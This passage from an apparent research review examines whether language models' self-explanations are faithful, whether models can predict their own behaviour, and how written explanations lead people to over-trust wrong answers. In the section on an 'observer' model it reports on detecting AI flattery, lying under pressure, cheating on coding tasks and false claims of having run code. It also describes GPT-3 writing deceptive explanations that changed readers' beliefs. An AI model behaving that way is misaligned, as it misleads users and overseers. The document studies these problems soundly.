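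Often no one-word explanation could have passed, so a pass rate of 26 per cent is better than it sounds. When there are only two possible answers, as with the tweets, removing the most influential word will change the answer if removing any single word will. In a sample of tweets, removing that word changed the answer about 30 per cent of the time for the larger model and 34 per cent for the smaller one. The smaller model's pass rate reached 30 per cent after training, so both models were fairly close to the limit for one-word explanations.

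The improvement carried over to some cases outside the training. After learning to name decisive words in tweets, the larger model also did better on sentence pairs (by 7 points) and headlines (by 4 points). Learning to name words also made it better at blanking out and replacing words in tweets. But models that had learned to blank out or replace words struggled on tasks they hadn't practised. Doi and colleagues left open whether any of this helps people who read the explanations.

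### Rewarding explanations that match the answer

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied full written explanations. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, they compared how much each word of a question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The model wrote five explanations for each question. The researchers ranked the question's words by their contribution to the answer and, separately, to each explanation, then chose the explanations whose rankings correlated most and least with the answer's ranking. They then used direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred text of a pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

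On a set of common-sense questions, this training raised the average correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.18 to 0.21 and barely changed its accuracy. Training on the preferred explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the improvement depended on the bad examples as well. Three annotators rated explanations from the original and retrained models about equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3, so a reader would be unlikely to notice the improvement.

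It is harder to say what improved. Admoni and colleagues measured the words' contributions in two ways, and training with one measure mostly didn't improve the score on the other. The same explanation scored best on both measures only about 20 per cent of the time, which is what chance would produce with five explanations to choose from, although the researchers describe the agreement between the measures as moderate. They conclude that the measures capture different kinds of importance, but at least one measure may also be too noisy to identify the better explanation.

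### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies the strange things that chatbots do in real conversations, a very different setting from tweets with words blanked out. Its system, CHIVE, looks for such behaviour and runs experiments to explain it. CHIVE samples up to 30 replies to each of many real users' prompts. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus, picks out an unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

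In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so Gemma had apparently relied on the input names more than on the arithmetic.

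Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train models in two ways. In the first, the model saw its own conversation and answered a yes-or-no question about one edit, such as whether renaming the inputs would change its description. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. In the second, the model learned to answer an open question about why it had behaved that way by reproducing the investigator's report.

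Yes-or-no training worked for both models tested, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On new investigations, both models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. Both also improved at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although they had not been trained on that task. Such transfer is unusual. Karvonen and colleagues cite another training method that raised scores by 35 points on hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

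The scores do not show how often the larger model failed to report an influence on its answers. Even after training, it answered yes for only 11 per cent of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question, and for 45 per cent of the cases in which a hint had changed its answer to an exam question. It almost never answered yes wrongly. Its probabilities therefore ranked the cases fairly well, but a user who read only its yes-or-no answers would have missed most of the influence.

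Results were weaker when the models were asked the open question of why they had chosen an answer. The larger model became better at naming the hint as the reason only when it had mattered, and its accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent. The smaller model learned to name the hint almost regardless of whether it had mattered. On the moral questions, it did so in 84 per cent of cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer and 82 per cent of cases where it hadn't.

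Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other models, which tried to predict the effect of edits. Explanations from before the training didn't help. Explanations from after it helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found gains instead, probably because their task was different. A patient's record has few details and two possible answers, so an explanation that names two or three relevant details will often be useful. A long conversation contains far more possible causes of an odd mistake.

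This also helps explain why yes-or-no questions are easier, since the model only has to judge a cause that someone else has proposed. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a user who has a proposed cause and access to the model can run the edit instead. Open questions would be more useful because the answers might name a cause nobody had considered, but the training didn't make those answers reliable.

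### Can a model explain itself better than others can?

Any sensible explanation of a model's answer about heart disease might help predict the model's behavior, even if another model wrote it. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's | Difference (points) |
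|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were more useful than outsiders' in every family, and none of the differences appears to be due to chance. But the outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. An outsider had seen only the case and the answer, so most of the explanations' usefulness came from general knowledge of how a model is likely to treat such a case.

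The small remaining advantage need not come from introspection. Most of these models reason before they answer, and their explanations could draw on that reasoning, though the Gemma models don't reason first and still had a small advantage. In a summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that a model may have learned facts about itself during training. It might have learned that it tends to weigh age heavily, without having any record of how it reached a particular answer. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. When it came first, it could have influenced the answer, which an outsider's explanation could not do.

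Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a stricter test. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of data. If both models relied only on that data, neither should be consistently more accurate. The model predicting itself was more accurate in every case, and this held when the models swapped roles, so a difference in capability could not explain the result. According to Karvonen and colleagues, however, Binder's team found no advantage for self-prediction when the task was to judge a hint's influence.

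Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on their yes-or-no questions. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, separately, on as many of the other's. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus used three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features to try to predict the effects of edits. It did no better than with the conversation alone.

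Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find an advantage for models explaining themselves, including on hints and with the same pair of model types. In much of their work, though, they tested descriptions of a model's internal activity rather than reasons for an answer. They took a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models, given that direction as part of their input, to describe the text that activates it, such as names of cities. On new directions of the kind used in training, Llama scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B 70. When the input was Llama's whole internal state at one word, Llama scored 50 and Qwen 21.

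This advantage seems to come largely from using the same internal format, which close relatives share. In the same experiment, Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, described Llama 3.1 8B's activity as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times as large, scored only 13 on whole internal states, but its score rose to 34 after Li and colleagues trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activity into the larger model's format. This kind of access is useful, but a model could have it without keeping track of why it gave an answer.

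The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, which uses the same parameters as the assistant that talks to users and answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. During training, they checked the observer's answers against the assistant's behaviour. They then tested whether it could detect flattery, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims such as having run code, and the influence of irrelevant values on numerical estimates. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data.

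The two trained outsiders may have scored low because the training suited them badly, in which case the observer's lead over them exaggerates the value of sharing parameters. A more capable outside model that had no special training and only read the conversations scored 0.828, well above both. The observer led this model by about 0.08, but the lead disappeared when both reasoned before stating a probability, with scores of 0.823 and 0.822. According to the paper, the observer may also have simply learned to model the assistant's behaviour, as an outsider would.

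The five studies differ in what they asked for and in what the explaining model had to work with.

| Study | Task | What the explaining model received | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain an answer, with no extra training | The case and the answer | Small |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict the model's behaviour | Text | Yes, but none with hints |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict the effects of varied edits | The conversation | None |
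| Li and colleagues | Describe internal activity and the effects of changes | Internal activity, or text with a hint | Yes, though close relatives matched it on internal activity |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Detect misbehaviour | The conversation | Large over trained outsiders, smaller over an untrained one |

Karvonen and colleagues don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues on hints, but they suggest that the effect may be fragile. Another possibility is that both models must learn the target's general habits before any private information becomes useful. A model would learn the relevant habits quickly from hints, which are all alike, but 24,000 examples may not be enough when the task covers thousands of unrelated mistakes. Repeating the experiment with several times as much data would test this. If more data stopped helping either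 model and Qwen still had no lead over Llama, Qwen's predictions would be unlikely to come from private information.

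## Do explanations in words help people judge a model's answer?

Mayne and colleagues asked whether an explanation helps someone guess a model's next answer, but a doctor usually has to decide whether to believe the current one. In most experiments with written explanations, people became more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong.

### Trivia questions with and without reasons

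Chatbots normally give an answer and reasons together, so it is hard to tell which of the two persuades people. Kim and colleagues separated them in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional system that the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers prepared Theta's replies by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer to each question and once for the wrong one. They then deleted the reasons from some replies and added three web links to others. Theta was right half the time, and participants did not learn during the experiment which of its answers were wrong.

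| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers tried 32 questions on a separate group of 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. On questions like these, the wrong answer tends to look more plausible. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes in general. The rows can still be compared fairly with each other, because every condition used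 the same questions.

Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 points when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between the two rises as significant, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to grow. Judging by their other measures, people could not tell good reasons from bad ones. Asked whether a reply justified its answer well, people gave explained answers an average of 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. With an explanation, 28 per cent wanted to ask a follow-up question in either case, compared with 71 per cent after a right answer and 65 per cent after a wrong one when there was no explanation.

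Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. At these rates, people would do better with both than with sources alone only if Theta were right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent of the time for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

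Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then put the country's population at about 213 million out of some 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contained evidence against it, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in ChatGPT's text, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

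Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT to answer similar questions, with no limit on how much they could ask it. In the first round, ChatGPT's opening reply was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of those cases.

### Checking facts quickly

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared ChatGPT's explanations with the evidence behind them. They used claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others, half of them true. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with a short text in which ChatGPT used the same paragraphs to judge each claim and explain why.

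People were 59 per cent accurate with no help, 73 per cent with the paragraphs and 74 per cent with ChatGPT's text. The text saved a lot of time, since people needed about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the similar averages conceal a large difference:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
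| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help at all. Its verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so people who read its explanations would have scored slightly higher overall by accepting every verdict.

This experiment can't show how much of the harm came from ChatGPT's reasons, because no group saw its verdict without them. The word "false" alone might have misled people too. The trivia experiment is better evidence on this point, although it found a smaller effect.

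Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41 per cent of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim stated that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave the same places of death and burial, so a reader could catch the contradiction without knowing who Hughes was.

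### Reasons written for a false verdict

A language model can also argue for a false answer on request. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how persuasive such arguments are. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, true and false news headlines and had it complete "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". For a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3's explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. The researchers checked the explanations and selected the more relevant and less repetitive ones, so people saw better text than GPT-3 usually produced.

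The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it labeled a false headline true or a true one false.

The researchers estimate that a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons misled people more, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

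Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as fake news often is. Another possible explanation is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings, since someone who already considers a true headline probably true can raise their rating only a little but lower it a lot. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so I put less weight on it than on the comparison with bare verdicts.

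Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its reasons, if true, would guarantee the verdict. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

This experiment produced its wrong explanations in much the same way as the trivia study, despite what its title suggests. Both studies told a model which answer to defend, and the model gave plausible reasons for whichever answer it received. Kim and colleagues called the wrong explanations incorrect, while Danry and colleagues called theirs deceptive.

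### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Most people in these experiments knew little about the questions. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

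Each person read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- the AI's suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a heat map, which colours the areas of the X-ray that contributed most to the network's prediction
- the suggestion with a written explanation in the style of a radiologist's report
- the suggestion with both

Participants believed that each condition used a different AI, but the same network made all the predictions. Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was right and rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation could score well even if the suggestion was wrong, for instance if it accurately described a shadow on the lung but attributed it to the wrong disease.

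Across all the X-rays, people were about equally accurate in the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, people who saw text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. If the AI is wrong about 30 patients in 100, the 7.3-point gap means about two more misjudged patients. People agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when its answer came with text alone, and 63.8 per cent on average in the other conditions.

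Kayser and colleagues conclude that text on its own leads to over-reliance. Their comparison of text with the bare suggestion is less clear-cut, because the overall differences they report for wrong advice are between text and the two conditions with heat maps. The strongest evidence against text comes from separating good explanations from poor ones. The researchers divided explanations into a better and a worse half by the radiologists' ratings, which gives four combinations:

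| | Worse half of explanations | Better half of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | Revealing: the weak explanation can expose the mistake | Misleading: true details support a wrong finding |
| The AI is right | Confusing: errors in the explanation cast doubt on a right finding | Convincing: true details support a right finding |

In the misleading cases, people who saw text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation, because correct details made the wrong suggestion more believable. In the confusing cases, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both, because they went along with the AI despite the poor text and the AI was right. Both results suggest that people paid too little attention to the quality of the text.

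People responded more to the quality of a heat map than to the quality of a text explanation. When a poor heat map accompanied correct advice, or a good one accompanied wrong advice, their accuracy fell by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, people were most accurate with text and a heat map together, by 7.1 points over text alone and 4.5 points over a heat map alone. A badly placed patch of colour may be easier to notice than an error in a fluent sentence. Consistent with this, when people rightly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful.

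The differences are modest, and some were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The advantage of combining text with a heat map when explanation and advice matched remained significant.

As with examples, the participants' preferences would have been a poor guide. On average, they ranked text alone first and heat maps last, below getting no explanation. They also estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

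*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, May 2026) reports a survey that points in the same direction but is much too small to be conclusive. It tested eight kinds of explanation, as well as diagnoses without one, on 33 participants, 15 per cent of them medical students. Participants saw one right and one wrong diagnosis with each. Overall, half of them trusted the wrong diagnoses. They gave the highest ratings to a written report combined with a box around the suspicious area, yet 32 per cent of the diagnoses they made with it were false and another 20 per cent were partly false.

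Heat maps alone led to the most false diagnoses in this survey, which doesn't fit well with the results of Kayser and colleagues. But the survey had only one wrong diagnosis for each format, so one difficult X-ray could account for that.

### Why written reasons persuade

Researchers have proposed several reasons for this effect, which probably work together. One is that readers take fluent writing as a sign of a good explanation. Kim and colleagues point out that people who lack the time or knowledge to examine an explanation have to rely on surface features, and language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. The features that make an explanation easy to follow may therefore also make people trust it too much.

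The best evidence concerns the length of explanations rather than their fluency. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read questions with a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that readers did not get from the explanations.

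In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some were a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

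Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the models' text doesn't convey their uncertainty. Training on human preferences may reward convincing text, or a model that has already given an answer may continue with text that makes that answer look likely. Readers were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", so they do pay attention to uncertainty when it is stated.

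A second proposal is that any reason makes a claim more acceptable. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Langer and others, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even a trivial one. Some comments in the trivia experiment fit this. Twenty-eight people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one of them said that its answer was too hard to trust without an explanation. They took reasons as a sign that an answer was reliable, although Theta gave reasons for its wrong answers just as often as for its right ones.

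The mere presence of reasons doesn't fully explain people's judgments, because they also responded to some of the content. They were less likely to accept explanations that contradicted themselves and, for false headlines, explanations whose logic didn't hold. They had much more trouble with explanations that were coherent but wrong.

Finding out whether a coherent explanation is true takes time. In the trivia experiment, people with sources spent about two minutes on a question when they opened one and one minute when they didn't. In the fact-checking study, reading the Wikipedia paragraphs took two and a half times as long as reading ChatGPT's text and gave the same average accuracy. Someone with many claims to check and no particular reason to worry about any of them could sensibly choose the quicker method, but she has no signal for when to slow down. The fact-checkers spent about as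 long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and the clinicians' speed didn't depend on how correct the explanations were, even though the top fifth of performers would earn double pay.

Readers may also lack the knowledge to spot an error. Several of the fact-checkers said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about a topic. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Doubting the model was not enough to make these people more accurate, because they had no better answer to give.

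Knowing more about a subject should help people judge explanations, but the studies reveal little about how much knowledge they need. The clinicians could read X-rays and still accepted wrong findings that came with accurate descriptions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation, though that may only show that people are bad at rating their own knowledge. Danry and colleagues also gave participants a short test of whether they stop to question their first intuition, and those who did well were not measurably better protected against deceptive explanations.

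The mistakes that people caught were often visible on the screen, such as two population figures that refuted a "yes", or a verdict of "false" above a sentence that confirmed the claim. Likewise, with explanations by example, people rejected wrong advice most reliably when they could see that the model had misjudged both similar cases. In the doctor's paragraph about the ECG, every statement agrees with the others and with the patient's record, so to spot a mistake she would have to know what the paragraph leaves out.

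### Judging the answer without understanding the model

These studies measured what people concluded about a question, a headline, an X-ray or the chance that an answer was right. Nobody had to predict how the model would answer a different question or identify what its answer had depended on. So the results can't show whether anyone learned how the model works, even where explanations improved people's accuracy.

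Most of the explanations were also poorly suited to teaching that, because they were written after the answer had been chosen. ChatGPT wrote Theta's reasons for answers that the researchers had chosen, and GPT-3 did the same for verdicts on headlines. Steyvers and colleagues had each model choose an answer and then explain it in a separate run. In the X-ray study, the program wrote the text after the network had made its prediction.

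Of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues watched using ChatGPT, nine thought its replies were at least somewhat faithful explanations of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the replies showed step-by-step working, and others because the replies cited sources. Three people firmly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT had learned to produce answers that look like explanations because people find those useful.

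Faithful explanations might not have prevented the mistakes in these experiments. Suppose the doctor's model classifies the man as healthy because of his ECG, exercise test and blood pressure, and its explanation lists exactly those reasons. The explanation is faithful, and everything in it is true. If the man turns out to be ill, Kayser and colleagues would call his case misleading, and the doctor would have had the same grounds for agreeing if the reasons had been made up afterwards.

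Faithfulness would help her more if the model had a bad reason, such as treating everyone under fifty as safe, which an unfaithful explanation might replace with something sensible about his ECG. How much faithful explanations would improve people's judgement depends on how often a model's mistakes come from reasons that look bad to the person reading them. None of these studies measured faithfulness, so they don't show how much it would help. Researchers could test this by showing doctors explanations that are equally convincing but differ in how well they pass tests of faithfulness, and counting how many of the model's mistakes the doctors reject.

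## What makes an explanation easier to check?

Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a result of that decision. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task and the person has enough to gain from a right answer.

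Explanations may have failed to help in some earlier experiments because they saved people little effort. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took roughly as much effort as reading the passage itself.

### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by having 731 people solve mazes with four possible exits, only one of them real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some people also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

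Drawing a path to the exit the AI suggested made people less likely to accept wrong exits in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made little difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is far less work than searching a large maze, but it saves little work in a small one.

The researchers also varied how easy the path was to check. When they wrote it out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each.

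People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part of their payment to see the path. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for one described in words.

These explanations were ideal, because a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw and a right answer never did. The stakes were also low. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't know whether the results extend to experts or to questions without a definite answer. They mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and wanted evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests.

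The path helped people because they could use it to test the answer. It didn't show how the AI had chosen an exit, since the AI was only simulated.

### Explanations that prove the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help with a single decision mainly by letting users check the AI's answer. They compare the highlighted path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even though the problem is slow to solve. A sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm works in much the same way. For a single decision, they consider ease of checking more important than faithfulness.

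Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five results with explanations that allowed verification showed it. Three of the other 24 did too, but in those cases the AI's answer and confidence score had been enough to produce it without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification, and the distinction isn't always obvious. They classified written reasons for answers about long texts differently in two studies, one of which let people question the AI.

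The doctor who judged 100 patients was right about 79 of them with her model's advice. If she could verify every answer the model gave, she would be right about 90. She would accept its 80 correct answers and use her own judgement for the other 20 patients, 10 of whom she had judged correctly.

### When no quick check exists

There is no such proof for the man with chest pain, who could be ill despite his normal readings. Fok and Weld think the same is true of most medical uses of AI, and of judging a review's tone or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

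In one example, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed to save her from doing.

Even unlimited effort may not be enough to check a forecast. Two loan applicants can have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld therefore object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. They would judge it by whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what anyone could know at the time.

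A fuller explanation can sometimes make it possible to check an answer. If a maze has three reachable exits and the question is which is nearest, showing a path to one of them does little to prove that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld didn't test this, but they expect that showing paths to all three would help, because people could compare their lengths.

### Asking questions about the model

Loan applications are a good test of what happens when people can learn a lot about a model but can't verify its answer. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten applications before and after seeing a model's advice, which was right 70 per cent of the time. Most participants could also see which details had counted most, find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, or edit an application and get a new prediction.

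Some participants used a dashboard, and others used a chat assistant with ready-made questions. In one version, the assistant directed people to the details they had relied on themselves. In another, GPT-4 answered questions that people asked in their own words.

| Shown with the advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
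| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with ready-made questions | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

People with these tools accepted more good advice from the AI but gave up many more of their own right answers. The evidence for the second effect is stronger than the evidence for the first. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

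People could edit a loan application to run the kind of test that researchers use on stated reasons. This quickly shows what the model responds to, but not whether the applicant will repay. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that the tools made people feel they understood the model better than they did. People who chatted with GPT-4 were the worst at naming the details that mattered most to the model.

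### Arguments for both sides

Another approach is to make people weigh the evidence themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes this from attempts to help people understand the AI. One version, called evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one.

In their fact-checking study, Si and colleagues showed sixteen people two texts for each claim, one in which ChatGPT argued that the claim was true and one in which it argued that it was false. On claims where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35 per cent with that explanation to 56 per cent with both arguments. Where the single explanation had been right, accuracy fell from 87 to 73 per cent.

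Showing both sides also helped users when ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong but hurt them when it was right. At these rates, it gives better results overall only if the single explanation is right less than 60 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT's was right more often than that. Users did about as well with Wikipedia passages as with the two arguments when ChatGPT was wrong, and somewhat better with the passages when it was right.

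Readers who see arguments both for and against a claim can compare them. In about 27 per cent of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed, people said that both sides had reached the same conclusion. For example, one claim referred to the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane*, and even the argument in its favour acknowledged that there was more than one. More often, in 42 per cent of the comments, people judged by which side was more convincing.

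That is a poor guide when the model invents facts. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. One text supported the claim, while the other correctly ranked him fifth. Readers could see that the texts contradicted each other, but could not tell from them which was right.

Giving people a source alongside the verdict didn't solve the problem either. Another group saw ChatGPT's single explanation with the Wikipedia passages it cited. When the explanation was wrong, this group was 43 per cent accurate, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw only the passages. The groups were small and the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanation added anything useful.

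### Explanations timed to a person's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation according to how much a person trusted the AI at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. For each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

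When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it strongly affected what they did. Doctors with high trust accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent when their trust was higher.

The researchers therefore gave people reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice they accepted. Compared with no explanation, the supporting reasons cut this total by 9 to 38 per cent when trust was low, and the opposing reasons by 19 to 36 per cent when trust was high.

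Persuasion alone wouldn't lower the combined rate of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. If a text made people accept ten points more of both the right and the wrong advice, the first error would fall as much as the second rose. The timed explanations lowered the combined rate, so they seem to have done more than trade one kind of error for the other. Showing explanations every time was less effective, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

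The approach also worked when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave advice on the science questions. With timed explanations, people with low trust rejected 44 per cent of its right answers instead of 65 per cent, and people with high trust accepted 42 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 56 per cent.

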